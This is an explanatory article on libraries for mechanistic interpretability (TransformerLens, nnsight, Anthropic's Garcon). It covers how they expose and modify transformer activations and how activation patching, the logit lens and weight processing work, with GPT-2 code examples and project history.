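# TransformerLens, nnsight and the libraries that open up transformers for interpretability research

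## How researchers read and change a transformer's activations

TransformerLens, nnsight and similar libraries let researchers read and change the values a language model computes while it runs. Researchers use them for mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained network's weights and internal values to try to work out how it computes its outputs. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a stack of layers repeatedly updates one vector for each piece of the text. The intermediate values in that process are called activations. TransformerLens dates from 2022. nnsight came later and can also work with models too large to run on a researcher's own machine. Both automate work that researchers can do by hand in PyTorch, the programming framework that most of the field uses.

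### One prompt through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny compared with current models, but interpretability researchers still use it as their standard model to study. Its weights are public, and Hugging Face hosts them. The company's documentation page, *GPT-2*, lists the model's dimensions: 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context window of 1,024 tokens.

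*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a much-studied task called indirect object identification with the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". A tokenizer first splits the prompt into 14 tokens, each a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. The space before a word is part of its token, so the same word can have two token numbers. Hugging Face gives 15496 for "Hello" at the start of a text and 18435 for "Hello" after a space.

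The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. This sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. For this prompt the stream is a grid of 14 by 768 numbers, and it keeps that shape to the end. Modular's *Transformer block*, a tutorial page on GPT-2's code, shows the two additions that each layer makes. With $x$ for the stream and LN for layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size:

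$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(x'))$$

Attention moves information between positions. Each of the 12 heads computes three vectors of 64 numbers at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the last token, "to", with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. It then averages the values using those weights, projects the result back up to 768 numbers and adds it to the stream. In GPT-2 small, a few late heads, which researchers call name movers, attend from the last token back to a name and copy it to that position. Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran 500 prompts of this kind in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, and the name movers placed on average 0.58 of their attention on the correct name.

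The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the 50,257 logits at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

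### What ordinary inference code throws away

A program that generates text needs only those last logits. An interpretability researcher wants nearly everything computed before them, including the residual stream after each layer, the 144 attention patterns, what each head and each MLP added, and sometimes the 3,072 values inside an MLP. Ordinary code frees each of these as soon as the next step has used it, to save memory. At the full 1,024 tokens, the attention patterns alone contain about 151 million numbers, more than the model has weights. Fast implementations of attention never store the complete pattern, so the standardising layer for nnsight described in *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) has to switch to a slower implementation before a user can read it.

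Hugging Face's GPT-2 can optionally return the residual stream after each layer and the attention patterns. It also stores keys and values from earlier tokens, but only to speed up generation. It has no option to return the output of a single head, and returning a copy of a value doesn't let researchers change that value before the next layer uses it. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), an annotated listing of the library's source code, the maintainers describe weights as "fairly easy" to extract from common implementations and activations as "much harder". In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of the field, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) attribute this to engineers building standard machine-learning software to train models, not to take trained ones apart.

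### A forward hook, and the work it leaves

PyTorch's built-in way to read and change activations is the hook, a function that the user attaches to part of a network and that PyTorch calls when that part runs. A PyTorch model is a tree of modules (the model contains layers, and a layer contains an attention module and an MLP), and any of them can carry a hook. *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the documentation page for the version that covers every module at once, specifies that the hook receives the module, its input and its output after the module has finished computing. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output. The following script uses a hook to silence the attention part of GPT-2's sixth layer, numbered 5 because the code counts from zero.

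```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "openai-community/gpt2"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name).eval()
prompt = tok("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to",
             return_tensors="pt")

def zero_output(module, inputs, output):
    if isinstance(output, tuple):
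        return (torch.zeros_like(output[0]),) + output[1:]
    return torch.zeros_like(output)

handle = model.transformer.h[5].attn.register_forward_hook(zero_output)
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        logits = model(**prompt).logits[0, -1]
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

The hook is on the attention module, `attn`, because that module's output is what attention adds to the residual stream. The output of the whole layer is the stream itself, so zeroing it would also erase the prompt and everything the earlier layers added.

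That is about twenty lines for one change to one model, and most mistakes produce no error message. The researcher first has to find the right module. In a question on Hugging Face's forum titled *GPT2*, a user who wanted the output of GPT-2 medium's twentieth layer put a hook on `transformer.h.19.mlp.dropout` and could not see why the numbers differed from the ones the model returned. That module is the last step of the MLP, so the hook captured what the MLP adds but not the resulting sum. Module names also differ between model families. Dumas notes that GPT-2's layers are under `model.transformer.h`, while those of Meta's Llama are under `model.model.layers`.

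Some modules return the activation alone and others return it in a tuple with extra items, which is why `zero_output` checks for a tuple. In version 4.54 of its Transformers library, Hugging Face changed the Llama and Qwen layers from returning a tuple to returning the activation alone. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code written for the tuple uses `output[0]` to extract the activation. When the layer returns the activation alone, the same expression selects the first prompt in the batch, and the script keeps running with the wrong data.

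Studying a single attention head takes more work because no module in GPT-2 corresponds to one head. In the version of GPT-2 in vLLM, a program for running models at high speed, one merged matrix computes all the queries, keys and values, as is usual, and the code then splits the result into three. To study one head, the researcher must split each third into 12 slices of 64 numbers. To find what that head alone added to the residual stream, the researcher must also multiply the head's 64 output numbers by the matching 64 rows of the output matrix.

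A hook stays on the model until somebody removes it. If a researcher forgets one in a notebook, it keeps altering every later run, including runs meant as untouched baselines. The `finally` line above guards against this. Researchers can also get token positions wrong. Some tokenizers put a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text, which moves every later position by one. A name that takes two tokens instead of one also moves everything after it by one. TransformerLens' maintainers trace most off-by-one position errors to the beginning-of-sequence token. They add that tokenizing two strings joined together may not give the same tokens as tokenizing them separately.

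### Ablation, the logit lens, direct logit attribution and patching

The script above performs an ablation, which removes a component's contribution and then runs the rest of the model. If the logit for "Mary" drops sharply, the component mattered on this prompt. Replacing the output with zero is crude, because later layers may never receive a zero there in normal use and may fail for that reason alone. Many researchers therefore use the component's average output over a set of prompts instead. Ablation is the simplest kind of intervention, which means deliberately changing an activation during a run to see the effect.

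The logit lens only reads. It takes the residual stream at some middle layer and treats it as if it were the final one. In the notation of Haklay and colleagues, the lens turns the stream $h$ at layer $l$ and position $t$ into a distribution over next tokens,

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_t^{(l)}))$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Applied at every layer, it shows roughly where "Mary" overtakes "John". Northeastern University's *Week 1*, the opening unit of a course on the subject, uses it as a first technique, and it is cheap enough to try on anything. It also fails on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gave no plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that its outputs are hard to interpret even where it seems to work, because a model may represent the same feature differently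 at different layers.

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component contributes directly to the model's output logits. The final residual stream is the sum of the starting vectors, the outputs of 144 heads and the outputs of 12 MLPs (plus some constant terms). The only nonlinear step between that sum and the logits is the last normalisation, and it becomes linear once the researcher fixes its scaling factor at the value it took in the run. The difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" then splits exactly into one number for each component. The method misses indirect influence, so an early head that marks "John" as a repeated name for a later head to use may score close to zero and still be essential.

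Activation patching can catch such a head. Zhang and Nanda describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and store its activations. The libraries call this store a cache.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, which differs in the detail that decides the answer. Here the second "John" becomes "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one chosen component with its value from the cache.

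If the third run swings back towards "Mary", the chosen activation carried information that decides the answer. The usual measure is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", rescaled into a recovery score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 1.4 after patching one head. The patch recovered 2.4 of a possible 4.0, a score of 0.6. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. A component that reduces the model's preference for the right answer can have a negative score. The scores of different components need not add up to 1, so 0.6 does not mean that this head accounts for 60 per cent of the behaviour.

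Researchers learn little from one score, so they repeat the third run for every head and plot the results as a grid. They are looking for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts, so a single grid for 144 heads takes 72,000 patched prompts. Trying variants of the experiment multiplies that number. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (September 2026), which studies how models recover from corrupted inputs, patches groups of positions at each layer. It also blends the two runs by moving every activation a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from its clean value to its corrupted one.

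How researchers corrupt the prompt can change the result. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a word, as above, with a popular alternative that adds random noise to the word's vector. On factual questions put to GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as the word swap did. On the names task, the two methods picked out different sets of heads, all of them in the published circuit, and when measured by logit difference, each method found only one of the three name movers. Noise also made a head in the first layer look harmful, though earlier work had shown that it helps. They tentatively suggest that noise gives the model inputs unlike those it normally receives, which disrupts the mechanism under study. They recommend swapping words and measuring the effect by logit difference. For a swap, both prompts must have the same number of tokens, or the cached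 value lands on the wrong word.

### Who does this work

The title page of their paper lists Nanda as "Independent" and Zhang at UC Berkeley, with a footnote that Zhang did the work while interning at Google. Independent work is interpretability research that students, academics, trainees and unaffiliated people do outside the large AI companies, though Zhang's internship shows that the boundary is not sharp. The paper's main experiments used only models that anyone can download.

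The libraries save independent researchers time, since much of a hand-written experiment is code for handling modules, tuples and slices. It is harder to say whether they explain the growth of independent work. Haklay and colleagues locate the bottleneck in the human expertise needed to form hypotheses and design experiments to test them, which the libraries do not provide. Freely downloadable models, training programmes, funding and the stock of published results worth following up all grew over the same years, and may also have drawn people in.

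## Hand-written hooks and Anthropic's Garcon (2020–2021)

Before TransformerLens, researchers studying a language model's activations usually wrote their own code for each project. Three projects from 2020 to early 2022 illustrate how much work this took and how much people learned anyway.

### The logit lens in a notebook

The logit lens needed the least code, all of which fitted in one notebook on Colab, Google's hosted notebook service. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), working with the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers.

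The blogger found that predictions form gradually. Early layers give nonsense or a word of roughly the right kind, and the middle layers often already contain a good guess. One exception was a text that repeats the words "when people say plasma", where the model predicts the second "plasma" correctly only in its very last layers. The blogger also concluded at first that the model discards its input almost immediately, because the lens output stops resembling the input token after the first layer. Two readers suggested comparing each layer with the input directly. The new plots weakened the claim by showing that later layers still ranked some input tokens, including "plasma", well above most of the vocabulary.

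In May 2021 the blogger added a second notebook that covered models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and separated the contributions of attention and MLPs. The weights of a 2.7-billion-parameter model take up about 10.8 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, and a free Colab session had about 12 gigabytes of memory. A small package for the logit lens, *Large autoregressive language modeling helpers*, therefore includes a low-memory loading routine. It can also compute one requested activation without running the later parts of the model.

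### Swapping neurons and heads between prompts

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, changed activations instead of only reading them. Their method, causal mediation analysis, comes from statistics and estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. In their example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their health. In the language model, the treatment is a changed word and the intermediate step is a neuron or an attention head.

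Their subject was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find out which neurons carried the change, they kept the "nurse" prompt and gave one neuron the value it takes when the prompt contains "man". This is activation patching under an earlier name. With $y$ for the ratio and $z$ for the neuron, the indirect effect averages the proportional change over all prompts:

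$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{\text{nurse},\; z \text{ from man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1\right]$$

They also ran the reverse experiment, changing the word while holding the neuron at its original value, to measure the effect that bypasses the neuron.

Testing every neuron in GPT-2 small on every prompt takes about 29 million interventions. Seventeen sentence templates and 169 professions gave 2,873 prompts, and the model has 768 neurons, in their sense of the word, at each of 13 levels (the embeddings and 12 layers). When they searched for the most important neurons as a group, they selected neurons in sets of 96 "for computational reasons".

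They chose attention heads with a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the head that increases the effect most. Picking ten heads out of 144 this way takes 1,395 trials, each over a whole set of sentences. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5.

None of this existed as a library. In the instructions for the *Mediation Analysis* repository, Gehrmann describes separate scripts for running the neuron experiments, the attention experiments and the searches, computing totals, and drawing figures. The scripts exchange results through files in several formats, and the one that searches for neurons works only with GPT-2. The conference paper, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, also covered only GPT-2. The longer version added five other models, but the team ran only some of the experiments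 on them.

### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used Vig's approach to study where GPT-2 XL stores facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They followed the three runs of activation patching, corrupting each prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name. In the third run, they restored one hidden state, the residual stream at one layer and one token.

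For a ten-token prompt, testing each of the 48 layers at each token takes 480 runs, each restoring one state. The team averaged the results over 1,000 facts and repeated the test for MLPs and attention separately. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

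A restored state might affect the output through the MLPs above it or through some other route. To separate the two, Meng and colleagues had to intervene at several places in the same run. They restored the clean state at one layer while holding the MLP outputs at that token to the values recorded in the noisy run. Restoring states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while the effect of restoring states in higher layers depended little on the MLPs. Freezing attention instead produced no similar gap. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

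They tested this by editing the weights of one MLP so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Computing the edit required further access to the model's internals, because they had to record activations inside the MLP over 50 short random texts and optimise a replacement output for the MLP until the model answered "Paris". On a standard set of 10,000 facts, such edits produced the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

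Meng and colleagues found that their results held across different noise settings, but Zhang and Nanda's comparison showed that the size of the middle-layer peak depends on whether noise is used at all.

The released code, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, supports GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and requires a GPU. One of its notebooks traces a fact through the model, and users can adapt it to any statement. Bau separately published *Utilities for instrumenting a pytorch model*, a few hundred lines of general hook code last active in April 2022. Its `Trace` class attaches a hook to a named layer, saves or edits the layer's output, and removes the hook when the block of code ends, which prevents the forgotten hooks described earlier. It can also copy values before the network overwrites them and stop the model once the chosen layer has run. The user still has to find module names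 and separate the attention heads by hand.

Other programmers had the same problem. According to the documentation for *torchextractor*, a PyTorch helper from roughly this period, people copy and paste whole model definitions just because the model does not return the value they want. Unseal, another small public library, wraps a model to make hooks easier to use, according to its *Hooks* page. So researchers could find some shared code, but it mostly handled the hooks, and they had to write the experiments themselves.

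### How Garcon worked

Notebook hooks become impractical when a model is too large for one machine, because its activations are spread over GPUs in different computers. Anthropic's researchers had this problem with their own models, and *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the internal tool they built to solve it.

A researcher first launches a server, giving it a name and the location of a saved model. Garcon automatically determines the model's configuration and the number of GPUs. The researcher then connects from a notebook and gets an object that represents the remote model. The researcher can also launch the server from a notebook, in which case it shuts down after an hour without use.

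Each model has a list of probe points, which are named places where a user can read or replace a value. The researcher writes a probe function, attaches it to one of these points and runs the model. The following example, adapted from the published ones, saves the activations inside one MLP at the last token:

```python
rmodel = garcon.connect("my-garcon")
tokens = rmodel.encode("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to")

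def keep_last(save_ctx, tensor):
    save_ctx.last = tensor[:, -1]

point = "layers.4.mlp.post_activation"
logits = rmodel.forward(
    tokens, probes=[rmodel.probe_points[point].probe(keep_last)])
saved = rmodel.recordings()[point]
```

The function receives the activation and a save context, an object on the server where it can store data for the researcher. As with PyTorch's hooks, a returned value would replace the activation, but this function returns nothing, so the run continues unchanged. The last line fetches the stored data. The same probes work on backward passes, which compute gradients, and a separate call retrieves the model's weights.

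The function runs on the server, so Garcon has to send it there. Python's standard tool for storing objects, pickle, saves a function only as a name to import, which fails if the other computer doesn't have the same file. Garcon uses cloudpickle, which also packs the function's code. Letting a server run any code it receives is acceptable only if its users are colleagues rather than strangers. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes nnsight's design, which relies on an intervention graph instead.

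The server runs one process for each GPU. The first process listens for requests and passes each one to the others, and they all carry it out in step because the GPUs exchange partial results during a run. A process that missed a request would leave the rest waiting. If the data the researcher asked for is on another GPU, the processes send it to the first one, which returns it to the notebook.

Elhage and colleagues admit that the interface is "somewhat unwieldy". A researcher has to create a probe, run the model and then fetch the results separately. Garcon stores only the activations that a probe specifies. Storing them all and letting the user choose afterwards would have been simpler, but would produce an enormous amount of data for a large model. A probe can also shrink the data before it leaves the server, for instance by keeping only a single token position or the length of a vector.

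The save context lasts from one input to the next, which matters most for searches over large amounts of text. Anthropic's researchers often wanted to find the tokens that activate each MLP neuron most strongly, and this could mean running millions of examples. Even GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and returning all their values for a million texts of 1,024 tokens each would mean sending about 150 terabytes. A probe that keeps a running top ten for each neuron ends with fewer than 400,000 values, plus the location of each. Elhage and colleagues estimate that returning the full activations would make this kind of job orders of magnitude slower.

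Anthropic wrote a wrapper called `easy_garcon` for simpler experiments, which look at how one text passes through the model. Its researchers compared Garcon's probes to assembly language and expected to build more convenient layers on top of them.

### Adoption inside Anthropic, and what outsiders got

By December 2021, Anthropic's interpretability team used Garcon for essentially all its work, and other teams used it for occasional exploration. The team used it even for models that would have fitted in an ordinary notebook, because loading a mid-sized model onto a GPU is slow and a server that stays on avoids the wait. Elhage and colleagues write that this "drastically reduces" the "time to first plot", the delay before a new experiment produces its first result. They are describing their own tool and give no timings. Its wide use inside the company is better evidence of its usefulness,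 since researchers who could write their own hooks still preferred a shared interface.

Garcon was about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on systems Anthropic already had for running models across many machines. An academic group would have had to build or borrow those systems before it could copy Garcon.

Anthropic did not release Garcon's code. Its index of interpretability work, Transformer Circuits Thread, lists Garcon as a description of tooling, while the adjacent entry for PySvelte, a tool for making interactive diagrams, links to its code. Elhage and colleagues say their implementation was "very tied" to Anthropic's models and infrastructure, and they invite people at other machine-learning labs to get in touch. The printed examples also contain errors. The one that switches off a neuron uses an undefined variable and has a mismatched bracket.

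Without Garcon, outsiders could still study small models, but less conveniently. Vig's and Meng's teams came mostly from universities, and the logit lens came from a blog. These projects succeeded, though, and people who gave up on the engineering left no papers to count. To study large models, outsiders would have needed the weights and a cluster of GPUs as well as Garcon. In early 2022, Meng's team was still waiting for EleutherAI, a group that publishes open models, to release one with 20 billion parameters.

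Attaching small functions to named points in a model didn't require a cluster or Anthropic's infrastructure. Neel Nanda, one of Garcon's listed authors, later wrote TransformerLens. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* uses it to load GPT-2 small on a free Colab account.

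## TransformerLens and how it works (2022–2023)

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. He had studied at Cambridge, done research internships, and worked on transformer circuits with Chris Olah at Anthropic before becoming an independent researcher (Filan, 2023). In the description of TransformerLens 1.0.0, Nanda recalls being "extremely frustrated" by the open-source tools he found when working independently. He credits Garcon with inspiring the library's core features.

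He wanted to minimize the delay between thinking of an experiment and seeing its result, and to let people enter the field without a company's infrastructure. He argued that many important open problems needed only a small model and a Colab notebook, so he could leave out the hardest part of Garcon, the server that runs one model across many machines.

Nanda first called the library EasyTransformer. He still used that name in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a post that advertises a training programme with a 13 November deadline. The first version under the name TransformerLens, 0.2.0, is dated 25 December 2022 in the release list on piwheels' *transformer-lens*, so the renaming falls in the last weeks of 2022. The release notes reproduced in Safety's *Transformer-lens* describe 0.2.0 as the first version on PyPI, Python's public package index. Version 1.0.0 followed on 16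 January 2023. Version 1.1.0, on 4 February, added ready-made functions for activation patching and included code from six new contributors.

By September 2023, Joseph Bloom was maintaining the library. His successor, Meyer, announced the next major version in *TransformerLens 2.0* in May 2024. Version 2.0 kept the library's design but split up a source file of nearly 3,000 lines. Updates during the 1.x series had sometimes broken users' code, but Meyer promised that code written for 2.0 would work with every later 2.x version. The design lasted until April 2026, when TransformerLens 3.0 introduced a different way of loading models.

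### One implementation for many models

A researcher who attaches hooks to a model's original code has to work with whatever modules its engineers chose. TransformerLens replaces that code. It contains its own implementation of a GPT-style transformer, a class called `HookedTransformer`, and converts each published model's weights to fit it. The user supplies a name:

```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
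```

For GPT-2, the conversion splits the merged matrix for queries, keys and values into three, then divides each by head. In layer 0, `W_Q`, `W_K` and `W_V` each have the shape 12 × 768 × 64, with one 768 × 64 matrix for each of the 12 heads. A researcher can select head 7's value matrix by its index without knowing how OpenAI arranged the original.

TransformerLens could load more than 40 models by the time its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* was written. They included the GPT-2 family, several models from EleutherAI, Meta's OPT and a set of tiny models with one to four layers that Nanda had trained for interpretability work. An analysis written for one model usually runs on another if the user changes the model name in the code. Nanda demonstrates this by repeating one of his experiments on DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with half as many layers.

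A single implementation needs many conditional branches because the model families differ in small ways. For example, the code listed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/* chooses between several kinds of final normalisation according to a setting in the model's configuration. TransformerLens' *Getting Started* says this makes the source hard to read, and Nanda wrote a separate, cleaner GPT-2 implementation for people who want to learn from the code. Someone also has to add each new architecture and check that its outputs match the original's.

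### A hook point on every activation

PyTorch's hooks attach to modules, so they can't access a value that the code computes and uses inside one module. Nanda's solution is a small module, `HookPoint`, that returns its input unchanged. The model's code passes every activation through a `HookPoint`, which makes each activation a module's output that an ordinary PyTorch hook can read or replace.

The notebook illustrates this with a network of two layers that has nothing to do with language. The first layer squares its input and adds 3, and the second squares the result and subtracts 4. The code inside each layer is

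```python
def forward(self, x):
    square = self.hook_square(x * x)
    return self.offset + square
```

With an input of 5, the first layer computes 25 and returns 28, and the second computes 784 and returns 780. A hook on the whole first layer would expose only the 28. The hook point also exposes the 25, and if a user replaces it with 0, the first layer returns 3 and the second returns 5.

In `HookedTransformer`, every hook point has a name that is the same for all supported models. These are the main ones in GPT-2 small's first layer, with the shapes Nanda's notebook prints for a single prompt of ten tokens:

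| Hook point | What it holds | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | residual stream entering the layer | 1 × 10 × 768 |
| `blocks.0.ln1.hook_scale` | the number LayerNorm divides by | 1 × 10 × 1 |
| `blocks.0.attn.hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` | queries, keys and values | 1 × 10 × 12 × 64 |
| `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` | attention patterns | 1 × 12 × 10 × 10 |
| `blocks.0.attn.hook_z` | each head's weighted average of values | 1 × 10 × 12 × 64 |
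| `blocks.0.hook_attn_out` | what attention adds to the stream | 1 × 10 × 768 |
| `blocks.0.mlp.hook_post` | MLP neurons after the nonlinear function | 1 × 10 × 3,072 |
| `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` | residual stream leaving the layer | 1 × 10 × 768 |

The attention heads have their own dimension, so users don't have to split a vector of 768 numbers into twelve pieces. Each hook point passes on a single tensor rather than a tuple.

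### Storing and changing activations

Two methods cover most experiments. The first, `run_with_cache`, runs the model and returns its output with a cache of every activation that passed through a hook point. The researcher decides afterwards what to look at:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
pattern = cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern"]
```

Garcon's designers had rejected this approach because it would produce too much data for a large model. On GPT-2 small, the cache for a 17-token prompt holds about 3 million numbers, or 12 megabytes at four bytes each. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the model's maximum, it holds about 480 million numbers, or nearly 2 gigabytes. To limit this, users can cache only the activations they name and stop the run after a chosen layer.

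The second method, `run_with_hooks`, runs the model with temporary hooks. With it, the central part of the earlier script that silenced attention in GPT-2's sixth layer becomes

```python
def zero(activation, hook):
    return torch.zeros_like(activation)

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_attn_out", zero)])
```

The method removes the hooks when the run ends. In the first versions, an error inside a hook function could leave the hook on the model, and version 1.1.0 fixed this.

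A hook can also collect data without changing anything, and the same hook function can be attached at many places at once. Nanda uses this to find induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. He feeds the model ten sequences, each with 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. In the second half, an induction head should attend 49 places back. His hook averages each head's attention at that distance, so a single run scores all 144 heads across the 12 layers, and head 5 in layer 5 stands out.

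Plain PyTorch hooks remained useful after this because they work on any model as soon as its developers publish it, and the values they read come from the model's original code. Boris the Brave (2023) announced *nice-hooks*, a small library for them, that May, four months after TransformerLens 1.0.0. The programmer had concluded from a short visit to an interpretability hackathon that the field's tools were bad.

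### How the library rewrites the weights

By default, `from_pretrained` also changes the weights' values. This weight processing simplifies the model without changing its output probabilities, except for rounding errors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists its four steps in version 2.16.1, and TransformerLens' *further comments* gives the algebra.

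**Folding LayerNorm.** Every part of GPT-2 that reads the residual stream first applies LayerNorm. Write $\mu$ for the mean of the vector $x$ and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, and ignore the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm centres and rescales the vector, multiplies each entry by a learned number in $\gamma$ and adds a learned number from $\beta$:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{LN}(x) = \hat{x} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

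Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A linear map with weights $W$ and bias $b$ always comes next. Multiplying out gives

$$\text{LN}(x)W + b = \hat{x}\,\underbrace{\text{diag}(\gamma)W}_{W'} + \underbrace{\beta W + b}_{b'}$$

The library stores $W'$ and $b'$ in place of $W$ and $b$, and drops $\gamma$ and $\beta$. It then subtracts from each column of $W'$ that column's mean. This doesn't change the layer's output, because the entries of $\hat{x}$ sum to zero and so cancel any constant added to a whole column.

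A vector of three numbers, $x = (4, 1, 1)$, is enough to check this. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, so $\hat{x} = (2, -1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Let $\gamma = (2, 1, 3)$ and $\beta = (1, 0, 1)$, and let the next layer compute one output with weights $(1, 4, 2)$ and no bias.

- In the original order, LayerNorm gives $(4, -1, -3)/\sqrt{2} + (1, 0, 1)$. Multiplying by the weights gives $-6/\sqrt{2} + 3 \approx -1.24$.
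- After folding, the weights are $(2, 4, 6)$ and the bias is 3. Applied to $\hat{x}$, they give $(4 - 4 - 6)/\sqrt{2} + 3 \approx -1.24$.
- After centring, the weights are $(-2, 0, 2)$. They give $(-4 + 0 - 2)/\sqrt{2} + 3 \approx -1.24$ again.

Folding cannot remove the division by $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ depends on the input and a fixed matrix cannot absorb it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which computes connections between components from folded weights, describes this remaining factor as one scalar per position. TransformerLens therefore has a hook point for the scale, which a researcher can read or hold fixed.

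**Centring what components write.** LayerNorm subtracts the mean every time a component reads the stream, so the mean never affects anything downstream. Adding 10 to each entry of the example, for instance, gives $(14, 11, 11)$ and leaves $\hat{x}$ unchanged. The library can therefore remove the mean beforehand by centring the output of every matrix and bias that writes to the stream.

This step fails for models that use RMSNorm, such as Meta's Llama models. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square without first subtracting the mean. The vectors $(4, 1, 1)$ and $(14, 11, 11)$ differ only in their mean, but RMSNorm turns the first into about $(1.63, 0.41, 0.41)$ and the second into about $(1.16, 0.91, 0.91)$. The output depends on the mean, so removing it changes the model's computation. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) shows that LayerNorm and RMSNorm give the same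 result when the input already has a mean of zero. A LayerNorm model with centred weights could therefore run with RMSNorm instead, but centring is still unsafe for a model trained with RMSNorm.

**Centring the unembedding.** Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, because the constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c e^{z_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

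The library shifts the logits so that their mean is zero. This changes the original model's raw logits but not its probabilities or the differences between logits. In direct logit attribution, a component's score for "Mary" then measures how much it raises the logit for "Mary" relative to the average logit across the vocabulary.

**Folding value biases.** Each head adds a constant bias $b_V$ to its values before averaging them. The attention weights sum to one, so the average contains the same constant whatever the head attends to. The library sets $b_V$ to zero and moves its effect into the bias of the whole attention layer:

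$$b_O' = b_O + \sum_h b_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

The last step doesn't change the output of an ordinary run, but it can change what an ablation measures. In the original weights, setting a head's output to zero also removes that head's constant. After processing, the constant belongs to the layer and remains when the head is zeroed, so the same ablation can give different results in the two versions of the model. Activation patching avoids this discrepancy because the constant is the same on both prompts.

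Processing helps most when researchers study weights directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) uses the steps to remove irrelevant components before comparing the directions that neurons read and write. The developers say in their notes that they don't know whether deleting the all-ones direction is useful. Version 3 of the library leaves the original weights unchanged unless the user requests processing.

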